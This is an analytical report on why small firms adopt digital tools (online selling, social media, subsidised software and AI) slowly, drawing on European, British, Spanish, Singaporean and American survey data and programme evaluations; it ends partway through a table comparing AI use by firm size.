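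The trained sellers' extra visitors came almost entirely from advertising. In a later paper, Jin and Sun examine whether shoppers had been overlooking good new sellers. Shoppers who looked at both new and established sellers in the same search were 1.3 percentage points more likely to buy from a given new seller than from a given established one. The difference shrinks to 0.3 points after allowing for the sellers' other characteristics. Buyers also returned fewer of the new sellers' goods and came back to those sellers more often.

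This suggests that some new sellers were good enough to succeed but too hard to find. The finding applies only to newcomers whom shoppers found, who were probably better than most. Advertising could help the others, but just 7% of new sellers advertised in their first year, and the training raised advertising by only 2.3%.

The training was free, practical and easy to ignore, much like the letter a government might send to firms in the contact model. It reached millions of people at almost no extra cost per person, so even a small benefit may have made it worthwhile. But most of these sellers seem to have needed customers, goods or money more than information.

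### What the lockdowns changed

In the spring of 2020, governments in much of the world closed shops and restaurants. Many small firms could then sell almost nothing except through online orders and takeaways. If habit or ignorance had been keeping firms offline, the closures gave them a chance to discover the benefits of selling online.

Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the pandemic as a catalyst in *SME digitalisation in the EU* (2025) and says that smaller firms digitalise more often out of necessity than strategy. Muhammad and colleagues interviewed people at 15 London restaurants, chosen to be as varied as possible. They conclude that lockdowns pushed restaurants towards digital tools, but that inertia, the owners' views of the technology and collaboration with others influenced how far each one went. Restaurants under the same rules therefore responded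 differently. Restaurants were also unusual in that they could sell much the same meals as before if somebody else delivered them, while businesses such as hairdressers had to serve customers in person.

The share of European firms selling online rose only modestly, from 16.4% in 2012 to 22.9% in 2022, which Eurostat calls a slight increase over recent years. Spread evenly, the rise is about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. Even if all of it had come during the lockdowns, it would amount to fewer than 7 firms in every 100. A modest jump could easily be hard to detect in a survey, given that Ireland's figures for small firms swing by three to five points.

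Online orders made no lasting jump as a share of turnover either. They made up 19.8% in both 2019 and 2020, then fell to 18% in 2022. In the 2025 survey, which covered 2024, the share was 19.5%, according to Trading Economics' *Share of enterprises' turnover on e-commerce*. The highest share on record, 19.83%, comes from the 2020 survey, which covered 2019, the last year before the pandemic.

These figures could miss much of what happened in small firms. Most of the turnover from electronic orders comes through EDI, which large manufacturers use heavily, so a car factory that stopped work in 2020 could cancel out the new web orders of many shops. The survey leaves out micro-firms, which include most corner shops and cafés. It also counts only orders that arrive through a system designed to take them, so a butcher who took orders by telephone or by private message on social media would still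 be counted as not selling online. The number of online sellers also doesn't show how many firms started selling online in 2020, since some may have replaced others that stopped or closed.

Under the threshold model, a lockdown might add some permanent online sellers. Suppose a web shop costs €3,000 to set up and €200 a month to run. In normal times it would earn a bookshop €250 a month before running costs. At €50 a month, recovering the set-up cost would take five years, so the owner sensibly decides against it. During a lockdown the same web shop earns €1,500 a month and pays for itself in under three months. When the bookshop reopens, online earnings fall back to €250, but the owner keeps the web shop because the €3,000 is already spent and it still makes €50 a month.

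A second shop, which sells gifts, would earn €150 a month from a web shop in normal times. It also opens one during the lockdown, but closes it afterwards because keeping it would lose €50 a month. A third shop, which would earn €500 a month online at any time, probably had a web shop before the lockdown.

A temporary shock therefore makes a lasting difference mainly to firms like the bookshop, whose normal online sales cover the running costs but would not have justified the set-up cost. Marketplaces had already shrunk this group by making it cheap to start. The shock could also have a lasting effect by showing owners that they had underestimated online sales, or by changing customers' habits. If people who first bought online in 2020 kept doing so, the gift shop's €150 might become €250, and it too would have reason to stay online.

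Most small European firms still did not sell online after costs fell and the lockdowns closed shops. Cheaper tools helped firms held back by the set-up cost, and the lockdowns gave others an urgent reason to try, but firms such as roofers still had no product to ship.

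## Social media accounts as a free business tool

A bakery that wants to sell online has to pay for a web shop or give a marketplace a share of each sale. But it can open a free business account on Facebook or Instagram in a few minutes, and someone on staff probably already knows how to use one. If money and technical skill had been the main obstacles to adopting earlier technologies, nearly all small firms should have a social media account by now, and the gap between small and large firms should have almost vanished.

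In 2025, 60.6% of small firms in the EU used social media, compared with 76.2% of medium firms and 89.1% of large ones, according to the Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *Small firms lag as EU social media use surges past 63%* (2026). Large firms were about 1.5 times as likely as small ones to use it, a lower ratio than for ERP software or online selling. But the odds of using it were 5.3 times as high for large firms as for small ones, almost the same odds ratio as for CRM software, which usually costs money and takes work to adapt.

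Growth has also slowed. The rate for all EU firms with at least ten employees rose from 37% in 2015 to 59% in 2021, according to in.gr's *Eurostat* (2022), or almost four percentage points a year. It then rose by little more than one point a year, to 61.1% in 2023 and 63.6% in 2025. In Austria, Statistics Austria reports a rise from 42% in 2015 to 68% in 2025.

This could be the top of an S-curve, but it may be too early to call it a ceiling, because growth in Australian business websites paused after 2001 and then resumed. In Spain, the share of connected firms using social media rose from 64.7% to 69.7% in one year, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y Comercio Electrónico en las empresas*.

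### Adoption without a project

The joinery firm had to plan for months to install ERP. In the bakery, a young assistant who already posts her own photographs might offer to post pictures of the cakes too, and open an account on her phone that afternoon. The owner doesn't have to compare suppliers, approve a budget or train anyone. Employees later brought chatbots to work in much the same way.

This informality can cause trouble later. If the assistant set up the account with her own phone number and only she knows the password, the bakery may lose the account and its followers when she leaves.

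In 2015, 48% of people and 37% of firms in the EU used social media, according to data.europa.eu's *Social media use in the EU*. By 2025 the figures were 67% and 64%, and countries with many private users tended to have many business users. The timing fits the idea that owners and staff took a private habit to work, but firms may have followed their customers instead, and adoption rates do not show who opened each account.

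Familiarity with social media was not enough to get firms to use it, though. In Romania, 80% of people used social media in 2025 but only 48% of firms did. *From side hustles to digital hustle*, an account by the consultancy BFA Global of a pilot project in Mombasa, describes a similar problem among Kenyan women with very small businesses. They knew how to use WhatsApp, Facebook, TikTok and Instagram, but using them to sell was harder.

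National income doesn't explain the differences between countries very well either. Malta had the EU's highest rate in 2025, at 88.2%, and Bulgaria had the lowest, at 41.5%. Albania is poorer than Bulgaria but reached 86%, according to Euronews Albania's *Eurostat*.

### The firms that stayed away

Almost every owner in Europe must have heard of Facebook, so the simplest contact model does little to explain why some firms have no account. In the threshold model, a firm may not join even though joining is free, because it expects little benefit or because the account takes too much work to keep up.

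As with websites, the benefit depends heavily on the trade. *Micro-enterprises have more often a profile on social networks than a website* (Lefebvre, 2024) reports that 66% of French micro-firms in hotels and restaurants used social media in 2022, compared with 22% in transport and storage. Restaurants have more to post than hauliers do, such as photographs of new dishes.

Among French micro-firms that used the internet, social media was more common than websites, at 44% compared with 37%. In Austria, where the survey covers only firms with ten or more workers, 92% had a website, 68% used social media, and just 2% had social media without a website. Free accounts therefore seem to have reached some micro-firms for which a website was too much trouble, while many larger firms paid for a website but did not use social media. The work of keeping up an account may explain this difference. An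 account needs more upkeep than a simple website, because an account with no posts for a year makes the firm look closed.

Keeping an account active also takes the same amount of time whatever the firm's size. An hour a day is 1.25% of working time in a firm of 10 people and 0.05% in a firm of 250. German figures for 2023 fit this explanation. Among firms that used social media, 94% of small ones and 98% of large ones were on networks such as Facebook or LinkedIn, according to Destatis' *Legal units using social media, by social media platform* (2023). The gap was wider for video and other multimedia sites (59% and 74%) and for blogs and microblogs (12% and 35%), which need a steadier supply of material.

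Large firms also have more reasons to be online. In Austria, 92% of them use their websites to advertise jobs or take applications, compared with 37% of small firms. Large firms are probably also more likely to recruit through social media, since a firm with 12 workers may hire only once a year.

### Having an account and using it

Some statistical offices also ask what firms do with their accounts, which gives an idea of depth of use. The table shows figures from the Hungarian Central Statistical Office.

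| Share of Hungarian firms | 2013 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use social networks | 26.9% | 39.9% | 49.0% |
| Use social media for image or marketing | 15.2% | 31.4% | 39.1% |
| Use it to obtain or answer customers' opinions and questions | 8.1% | 21.5% | 20.5% |
| Use it to involve customers in developing products | 2.3% | 6.5% | 5.3% |

Between 2019 and 2023, the share of firms on social networks rose by nine percentage points and the share using social media for marketing rose by almost eight, but the share using it to deal with customers' opinions and questions did not rise. Many of the newer users seem to use their accounts only to post announcements. A firm can do that whenever it has time, but customers who ask a question expect an answer the same day, and everyone can see an unanswered complaint.

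Many Finnish firms used social media for more than marketing. Of those on social media in 2017, 89% used it for image or marketing, 58% to respond to customers and 53% to recruit staff, according to Statistics Finland's *Use of Information Technology in Enterprises 2017* (2017). This range of uses may be one reason Finland's adoption rate is so high, since a firm with nothing to advertise may still need to hire.

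### What a free account costs

The largest cost is usually somebody's time. Afnic's *Réussir avec le web 2025* (2026) draws on an online self-assessment completed by about 2,500 French firms, 92% of them micro-firms. Afnic manages .fr web addresses, so it has an interest in firms being online. It found that 44% of the firms spent an hour or more a day on their online presence, including websites. An hour a day comes to €4,600 a year, assuming 230 working days and €20 an hour. Two-thirds of the firms had an annual online budget of less than €300, so for many of them the budget was a small part of the total cost.

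Nearly half also updated their content once a month or less. This is hard to reconcile with spending an hour a day on social media, unless owners spend much of that time on messages or overestimate it.

Only 27% called the time profitable, while 39% found the internet useful but couldn't measure whether it was profitable. An earlier edition, Afnic's *La présence en ligne chez les TPE PME* (2023), asked specifically about social media. In that edition, 6% of micro-firms called their time on it entirely profitable, compared with 21% of small and medium firms.

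The 2025 edition also reports that the share of firms on social media fell from 75% to 64% in a year. The fall may largely reflect which firms answered the survey, rather than firms abandoning social media. More than half of the firms in the sample had existed for less than a year, and only 54% of these new firms used social media, compared with 75% of those at least three years old.

A second drawback appeared as the platforms filled up. Platforms choose what to show each person, so a firm's followers do not automatically see its posts. In 2014 Facebook acknowledged that businesses' unpaid posts were reaching fewer people, and said that more material was competing for the same space. In 2018 it announced that it would favour posts from friends and family, though firms could still pay to reach their followers.

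Suppose a café owner spends three hours a week on social media posts and values that time at €60. The posts get 2,000 views a week, one view in a hundred brings in a customer, and each customer leaves €5 after ingredients. The café earns €100 from the posts and is €40 better off after counting the owner's time. If the platform then halves the unpaid views, the café earns €50 and loses €10 a week. The owner can buy back the lost 1,000 views, which is better than giving up posting if they cost less than €40. The platform can charge more for access to a following that is worth more to the café.

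In 2025, 71% of the French firms bought no online advertising, six percentage points more than the year before. In Ireland, 75% of firms with ten or more workers used social media in 2023, while 22% targeted advertising by people's web content or searches, according to CSO's *Three-quarters of enterprises in Ireland used social media in 2023*.

A firm can also lose its audience altogether. When the Indian government banned TikTok in June 2020, businesses that had built a following there had to start again elsewhere.

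### Do followers and posts bring in sales?

People who follow Starbucks on Facebook spend more at Starbucks than other people do. John, Emrich and colleagues (2017) give three possible reasons in *Does "Liking" Lead to Loving?* Joining the page might make anyone buy more, it might make only people who already like the brand buy more, or regular customers might be more likely to join. Differences between small firms with and without accounts are similarly hard to interpret, because the accounts may not have caused them. The same was true of websites.

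John and colleagues used random assignment to separate the explanations. In one experiment, they randomly chose which of 767 people with Facebook accounts to ask to "like" Coca-Cola's page, in some cases for a payment of up to 50 cents. In others, they first asked who was willing to like a brand and then let only a random half of them do it. Across experiments with more than 14,000 participants, clicking the button did not improve people's opinion of a brand or make them buy more; fans bought more because they were already fond of the brand.

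This evidence is strong for famous brands but weaker for a new bakery, because people might learn that it exists from its page. John and colleagues also did not test what a firm can achieve by talking to its followers.

Daniel Mochon and colleagues ran an experiment with the wellness programme of a large insurer, in which customers earn points for healthy behaviour. They randomly invited some new customers to like the programme's Facebook page. The sample was 7,470 people, according to the American Marketing Association's *The Real Value of Facebook Likes* (2021). Brannon's *Facebook ‘likes’ don’t work like marketers think they do* reports that invited and uninvited customers earned the same number of points over four months. The invited group earned more only after the insurer paid Facebook to show them two posts a week. Over two months, they earned 8% more points than the uninvited group.

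An experiment on small firms found a much larger effect. Cheng and Jiang (2025), in *Effects of social media marketing on rural tourism product sales*, recruited 142 guesthouses, restaurants and other tourism businesses in southwest China, with two to eight workers each. A randomly chosen half received 16 weeks of help with social media, and their monthly sales rose by 7,385 yuan (about $1,000), or 23%, relative to the rest.

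Because the firms were randomly assigned, the result is hard to attribute to better firms posting more. But these businesses did far more than open an account. They received training, technical help and content templates, and each week they posted about four short videos and spent nearly five hours selling by live video. The experiment cannot show what they would have achieved without that help.

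The paper's numbers also conflict. It gives the extra revenue over 16 weeks as 29,540 yuan per business in one place and as a total of 112,345 yuan in another. The 23 extra customers a month, at 176 yuan each, would account for only about 4,000 of the extra 7,385 yuan a month. Hard work on social media, with expert support, probably did raise sales, but the 23% figure is unreliable.

There is much more evidence on paid advertising. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 200,000 American advertisers on Facebook and Instagram by hiding their advertisements from a random fraction of users. Each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue on average. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms.

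At $3.31 in revenue per dollar of advertising, a firm breaks even only if it keeps at least 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs. The potter who keeps €7 on a €40 teapot would get back only 58 cents for every euro spent, unless the new customers returned or also bought in person. The study also covers only advertisers that were trying to increase purchases and could record them on their own websites, so it provides little evidence about a café without a web shop.

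Returns were 22 to 122% higher among advertisers with more experience, depending on the measure Tadelis and colleagues used, and experience helped only those that kept adjusting their campaigns. This suggests that advertisers learn, although those with poor results may also have quit early, leaving better advertisers in the experienced group. Mississippi State University Extension, the American university's outreach service, tries to make this learning easier. Its staff work one-on-one with small-business owners to build Facebook pages, then teach them to run simple experiments.

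Such experiments are difficult for a business with few customers. A café that averages 40 customers a day will often have six more or six fewer by chance. If an advertisement brings in two extra customers a day, the owner would need to count customers for roughly 80 days with it and 80 days without it to tell the increase from chance variation. A chain with 100 cafés could collect as much data in two days.

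## Public programmes to speed up small firms

Many governments think small firms adopt digital technology too slowly, and since the late 1990s they have tried to speed them up with targets, discounts, vouchers, advice and training. Each kind of programme is based on an assumption about what holds firms back, such as price or a lack of information, skill or time. Evaluators can use a programme's results to test that assumption, but only if they estimate how many of the firms would have adopted the technology without help.

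### The adoption ladder

Around 2000, Britain's Department of Trade and Industry used a diagram called the adoption ladder to show small firms how to go online. A firm would start with email, get a website, and then sell through it (e-commerce). Next it would connect its systems to those of its customers and suppliers (e-business), and at the top it would become a "transformed organisation". UK Online, the government's campaign to promote the internet, had targets for small firms that accompanied the ladder.

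Martin and Matlay (2001), in *"Blanket" approaches to promoting ICT in small firms*, objected that the ladder and the targets treated all small firms as alike and assumed they adopt technology in a fixed order. They wanted support to vary with a firm's size, age, management and existing technology. Costello and Moreton, in *Towards a Model of Technology Adoption*, point out that the ladder was flexible only in letting firms start above the first rung, and that it made no allowance for a firm's industry, its finances or its owner's skills.

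Taylor and Murphy (2004) also rejected the linear model in *SMEs and e‐business*. They argued that the government was preoccupied with the take-up of e-commerce, which is only a means to an end.

Evidence from earlier digital technologies mostly supports the critics. Many French micro-firms use social media but have no website, and Lithuanian firms seem to have started selling through online marketplaces without building their own online shops. A roofer who goes no further than email may also be making the right choice, but would miss a target for online selling.

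Still, some steps depend on earlier ones. A firm can't analyse its sales with software until it has decent sales records. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2026) found that firms tend to build their use of AI on basic digital tools they adopted earlier, though well-run firms may simply be quicker to adopt both. A ladder is also easy to explain, whereas tailored advice requires somebody to get to know the firm. A ladder is easier to defend as a guide to what a firm needs first than as a target for every firm.

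### Discounts and vouchers

UK Online later closed, and Costello and Moreton complained that Britain then had no national strategy for technology adoption by small firms. In January 2022 the government tried again with Help to Grow: Digital, a £296 million scheme meant to support 100,000 firms by March 2025. It paid half the price of approved new software for up to a year, to a maximum of £5,000. A website helped owners work out what they needed and compare products. The government therefore assumed that firms lacked both money and information.

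The government closed Help to Grow: Digital to new applications after about a year. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) counts 1,507 applications, 1,377 vouchers issued and 830 redeemed. The redemptions were less than 1% of the target, and a firm could redeem a voucher just by starting a free trial. Even if all 830 firms had used the full £5,000, the discounts would have cost £4.15 million, or 1.4% of the budget.

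Many owners had never heard of the scheme. It covered only accounting and CRM software at first, and added software for online selling in July 2022. People interviewed by RSM UK Consulting thought officials had been too cautious, putting fraud prevention and product vetting ahead of a wide choice. A large share of the firms that took part already knew what software they needed, although the scheme was meant for firms that didn't.

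The discount was probably also too small to matter to many firms. If an accounting program costs £25 a month, a half-price discount saves £150 over a year, which may not be worth applying for. The discount is larger for a complicated system, but it would not have reduced the 1,600 hours the joinery firm spent on adaptation. The government had planned to add one-to-one advice, but it closed the scheme before doing so.

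This was a poor test of whether price holds firms back, because owners who didn't know about the discount couldn't respond to it. Spain had no such trouble finding applicants.

Spain's Kit Digital programme opened in March 2022 with €3.07 billion of EU money. According to DigitalES's *Faqs*, vouchers were worth €12,000 for firms with 10 to 49 workers, €6,000 for those with 3 to 9, and €2,000 for the smallest firms and the self-employed. Firms spent them with approved suppliers, called "digitalising agents", who also installed the website or software. The programme therefore reduced the price and made up for some of the skill and time that firms lacked.

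Kit Digital also led sales agents to approach thousands of owners. In *Evaluación de la segunda convocatoria del programa Kit Digital*, a survey by Red.es, the agency that runs the programme, 21% of firms with 3 to 10 workers said they had heard about it from an agent who contacted them. Some praised their agents for handling the whole application.

By November 2025 Spain had awarded more than 860,000 grants, against a target of 676,000, and firms had completed more than 500,000 projects (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López hace balance del Kit Digital, que supera las 860.000 ayudas*, 2025). The ministry also reports that automation cut the time to process an application from three hours to three minutes. Spain's programme was easier to hear about than Britain's, covered more kinds of product, and offered firms with at least 10 workers vouchers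 worth more than the British maximum. The comparison therefore can't show which difference mattered most.

### Who would have bought anyway?

A programme that hands out many vouchers can still change little if most of the firms would have bought the technology without them. Red.es' *Evaluación de resultados de la primera convocatoria de empresas beneficiarias* (2025) reports what 4,918 recipients with 10 to 49 employees said they would have done without the voucher. Two-thirds (67%) said they would probably have bought something similar in the future, and only 11% said they would not have.

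If only that 11% were extra adopters and every firm spent its full €12,000, the public paid about €109,000 per extra adopter. If all the firms outside the 67% were extra adopters, it paid about €36,000 for each. As with the subsidised invoicing programme, much of the money went to firms that would probably have bought anyway.

The British answers look much better. In RSM UK Consulting's follow-up survey, 75% of firms said they would not have bought the software without the discount. But only 106 firms replied, 9% of those asked, and the question differed from the Spanish one, which was about buying something similar at any time in the future. An owner who had planned to buy software in three years' time could answer truthfully and be counted as an extra adopter in Britain but not in Spain.

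For that owner, the voucher brings the purchase forward by three years. This is a benefit, but a smaller one than the voucher would have with a firm that was never going to buy. Owners' answers about what they would have done without the voucher are also unreliable, especially if they hope for another grant.

Figures on what the firms already had are firmer evidence. The table shows Red.es figures for the smaller Spanish firms, as shares of all recipients surveyed.

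| Tool | Had it before | Used voucher to get it for the first time | Used voucher to upgrade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 58.1% | 26.8% | 34.9% |
| Social media management | 22.5% | 18.1% | 10.9% |
| Customer management | 24.4% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Process management | 16.6% | 16.2% | 8.1% |

More than half of the firms that spent the voucher on a website already had one, while two-thirds of those that chose process management software were new to it. An upgrade can be useful, but it doesn't add to the number of adopters. Even the first-time figures are upper limits on the programme's effect, since some of those firms would have bought the tool anyway.

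As evidence of success, Red.es reports that the share of larger recipients with a high or very high level of "digital intensity" rose from 38% to 51%. A rise would be expected among firms that had just received digital tools, and the evaluation has no comparison group to show how much other firms changed in the same period. Average revenue also rose by 18% between 2021 and 2023, but Spain was recovering from the pandemic and prices were rising quickly.

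The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública also says that productivity rose by up to 65%, but this looks like a misreading. *More productive, more sovereign*, in which the trade association European DIGITAL SME Alliance argues for EU-wide vouchers, gives 65% as the share of firms that reported a medium or high contribution to productivity. That share doesn't measure the size of the gains, which may still be tiny.

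In its *Informe de fiscalización de los procedimientos de gestión* (2026), the Tribunal de Cuentas, Spain's court of auditors, set out to examine how Red.es managed its projects, followed the law and guarded against fraud, not whether the vouchers changed what firms did.

Even with the vouchers, 66% of the larger recipients surveyed said they found it hard to tell which technologies would suit their business. Spain had paid for a product, but a firm that doesn't know what it needs may buy whatever the agent sells.

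### An approved list in Singapore

Singapore's SMEs Go Digital programme tries to make choosing software easier. Officials list suitable products, and the government pays part of the price. New firms and beginners can get a Start Digital grant for basics such as accounting software, while the Productivity Solutions Grant covers more advanced or industry-specific tools. According to Gan's *Written reply to PQ on tracking post-disbursement outcomes of Productivity Solutions Grant*, products and suppliers that do badly come off the list.

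Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023) says the programme is meant to help small firms find suitable software and pay for it. In the ministry's data, the number of firms taking their first Productivity Solutions Grant rose from 2,370 in 2019 to 9,545 in 2020. The maximum subsidy also rose in 2020, from 70% to 80% of the price, which cut the firm's share by a third. But lockdowns began that year too, and tools for remote work had been added to the list of subsidised software, so the lower price may explain only part of the rise.

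The ministry estimated that an average Productivity Solutions Grant raised value added per worker by 3.0%, and that a Start Digital grant raised it by 1.8%. It used annual data for 2017 to 2020 to compare changes in firms that received grants with changes in firms that did not, and to compare recipients of large and small grants. It allowed for trends in each industry and for fixed differences between firms.

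The smallest firms, with revenue under S$1 million, gained the most, at 6.4% and 4.4%. This fits the ministry's view that searching and paying are hardest for them, but the same program may also make a bigger difference to a firm with five workers than to one with fifty. Under the Productivity Solutions Grant, software made for one industry raised value added per worker by 4.0%, compared with 2.4% for general software. This supports Martin and Matlay's argument that small firms need different things.

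These estimates are better evidence than a survey of satisfied recipients, but the firms chose whether to apply. Recipients had been less productive than other firms the year before, so some may have been recovering from a bad year. Others may have applied because they had started to grow. The ministry also left out firms that seemed to have closed.

Even if the 3.0% figure is correct, it does not show how much of the gain was due to public money, because a firm that would have bought the same software at full price would have gained anyway. The evaluation measures how recipients performed but does not estimate how many of them would have gone without the software if it had not been subsidised.

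### Advice, training and the next obstacle

The best way to find out what a programme adds is to offer it to some firms at random. Britain tried this between 2018 and 2022 with Business Basics, a £9.2 million programme, according to the UK government's *Business Basics Programme*. It funded 32 small projects to encourage small and medium-sized firms to adopt existing technology and management methods, and 17 of the projects were designed as randomised trials.

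In *Unpicking the Productivity Puzzle*, Phipps and Fuller (2024) judge that only 8 of the 17 projects succeeded as trials. Most of the others failed because too few firms joined or answered the surveys, and the pandemic made both problems worse. In almost every project, getting owners to take part was harder than expected, even though the help was meant for them. Five of the eight successful trials found some benefit, at least at the first step, but some of those five were about management rather than technology.

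The most relevant trial tested Evolve Digital, a programme for family firms in England with fewer than 50 employees and little digital technology. *Evaluation of the Evolve Digital programme to promote digital adoption* (Jibril, Mensmann and colleagues, 2022) compared two randomly chosen groups. One group had 42 hours of online workshops, where owners learned from a facilitator and each other, while the other had only online materials to study alone.

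Six months after the workshops ended, the first group's confidence in using digital technology was about half a point higher on a five-point scale. Its intention to adopt more technology had risen by a similar amount, though Jibril and colleagues advise caution about this second result because the groups had differed at the start. The workshops had no significant effect on the number of technologies that firms adopted.

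The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. The organisers hoped for 140 firms in each group but had trouble recruiting them. They would have needed about 1,100 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 20% to 25%. Six months is also a short time for a small firm to choose and install a system. Still, the result is a reason not to treat confidence, or an intention to buy, as adoption.

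Information alone did no better in other trials. In a Cheshire project on digital accounting and payments, a webinar with other business owners was no better than written information at raising awareness or prompting steps towards adoption. Another project sent reminders to firms that had registered for invoicing software but not tested it, and only two businesses went on to use it enough to meet the trial's threshold.

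The Cheshire project also shows why removing one obstacle may not be enough. When firms joined, they said they didn't know enough about the technology. Once they knew more, according to Phipps and Fuller, they worried instead about the cost, or about lacking the skills and staff to install it.

Suppose a firm must take four steps to adopt a tool: hear about it, decide that it is suitable, find the money and find the time. If half of the firms that reach each step fail at it, about 6 firms in 100 adopt the tool. An information campaign that gets every firm past the first step doubles this to 12 or 13. Nearly nine in ten firms still don't have the tool, and an evaluator with a small sample might not notice the change.

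Longer and broader help may work better, though it costs much more per firm. In China, 16 weeks of hands-on support seems to have helped rural tourism businesses' sales far more than free tutorials helped those of online sellers.

Britain's Help to Grow: Management, which began in 2021, offers owners and managers a 12-week course with a mentor. It includes a module on digital technology but mainly teaches how to run a business. Ipsos' *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2026) reports that the government cut the target from 30,000 firms to 10,000 because of low demand, and that 9,847 business leaders had taken part by March 2025. They had to pay £750 each, yet the course attracted far more firms than the software discount did. The most common reason people gave for dropping out was other demands on their time.

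Firms that took part were more likely to survive, but Ipsos found no significant effect on their growth or productivity. The business data ran only to March 2023, which is early for such effects to appear. The firms had volunteered, and owners who sign up for 12 weeks of classes may be more determined than others to keep their businesses going, which could explain some of the difference in survival.

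### Support for AI

British policy on AI has again started with a national goal. The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce wants the country's small and medium-sized firms to be the most digitally capable and "AI confident" in the G7 by 2035. Like the UK Online targets, this goal covers all kinds of firms at once. The Evolve Digital workshops improved confidence without a detectable rise in adoption, so a survey of confidence would be a poor way to judge progress.

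Stratton and colleagues recommend that the British government concentrate on the early stages of adoption, when owners are working out what they need and choosing a product, and that it develop support specifically for AI. Owners said AI was the technology they understood least, which is a good reason to offer them impartial information. But they also named cost as their main obstacle and asked for free trials and financial help. The experience of the Cheshire firms suggests that cost will remain a problem after the government has helped owners understand AI.

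Spain's Kit Consulting programme offered firms with 10 to 249 employees vouchers worth €12,000 to €24,000 to spend on consultants. Marabelia, one of the suppliers, lists AI among the subjects covered in *What is Kit Consulting?*. Applications closed in March 2025. According to Newsbook's *El 82% de las empresas beneficiarias del Kit Consulting también lo son* (2025), 82% of the firms that received this help had also received a Kit Digital grant. The advice mostly went to firms that already knew how to get a grant, and many of them may have bought their software before getting advice on what to buy.

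The EU as a whole relies more on advice and training. Its network of European Digital Innovation Hubs lets firms get help and test technology before buying it. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 directed the hubs towards AI. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wants to add vouchers modelled on programmes like Spain's. In the United States, federally supported Small Business Development Centers have long given owners free advice, and members of Congress introduced the AI for Main Street Act in 2025, which would add AI to the centres' work.

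The hubs and the American centres help firms that come to them, so client counts and satisfaction surveys cannot show how many of those firms would have adopted AI without the advice. A programme with more applicants than places could choose firms by lottery and, a year later, ask both winners and losers which tools they use and what for.

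## How many small firms use AI, 2018 to 2026

Several years before ChatGPT, the US Census Bureau asked about 850,000 firms about their use of AI in its 2018 Annual Business Survey. The survey covered five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. In *AI Adoption in America* (2024), Kristina McElheran and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five, although most very large firms used at least one. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the rate to just over 18%.

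Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a firm usually had to buy or commission an AI system for one particular job, such as spotting faulty parts on a production line. After the release, anyone with a browser could try a general-purpose AI tool, and an annual survey was too infrequent to track the change in use.

### A quarter of American firms

The Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) in September 2023. Every two weeks it sends the survey to 200,000 firms from a sample of 1.2 million, so each firm receives it about once every twelve weeks. The survey covers micro-firms but not businesses without employees. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, about 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025.

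At first, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%.

The old wording had missed a lot of AI use in office work. A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no, because it wasn't using the chatbot to make furniture. Allen's figures imply that when the question changed, the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services, where the product is often a document. A chart that joined the two series would show a jump in AI use that came from the change in wording.

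The national rate of AI use among firms stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It rose to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

After an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two readings under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have made little difference.

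About a tenth of firms surveyed in late 2025 said they did not know whether they used AI. The published rate seems to count them as non-users. In early October, for example, 27.6% of health care and social assistance firms said yes and 63.0% said no, which leaves 9.4% unaccounted for. If the national share who did not know was similar, excluding those firms would raise the national October rate from 24.6% to about 27%.

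Firms' plans have predicted total AI use fairly well. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 22% of firms in the winter of 2025–26 expected to be using AI within six months. In June, 21 to 22% were using it. These are totals, so some firms that planned to use AI may have dropped the idea while others took it up without planning to.

### Europe and Britain

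Among EU firms with at least ten workers, the share using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's figures. The 2024 share was 13.5%, according to BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*.

Several national statistics offices published figures for 2026 in November. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rate rose by 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Latvia's rose by 6.3 points to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*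 (2026). In all three countries, the number of firms using AI grew by between about 40% and 50%. The same growth across the EU would put its 2026 rate at nearly 30%.

The table shows how strongly AI use depends on firm size. The EU figures are Eurostat's, as given in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, and the German figures are from Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026), which cites Destatis. The Irish figures come from the CSO. The American row uses BTOS averages for the twelve weeks to 4 October, and its small-firm rate is the midpoint between the rates for firms with 10 to 19 workers and firms with 20 to 49.

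| Place and year | Small firms | Large firms | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 41% | 30 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
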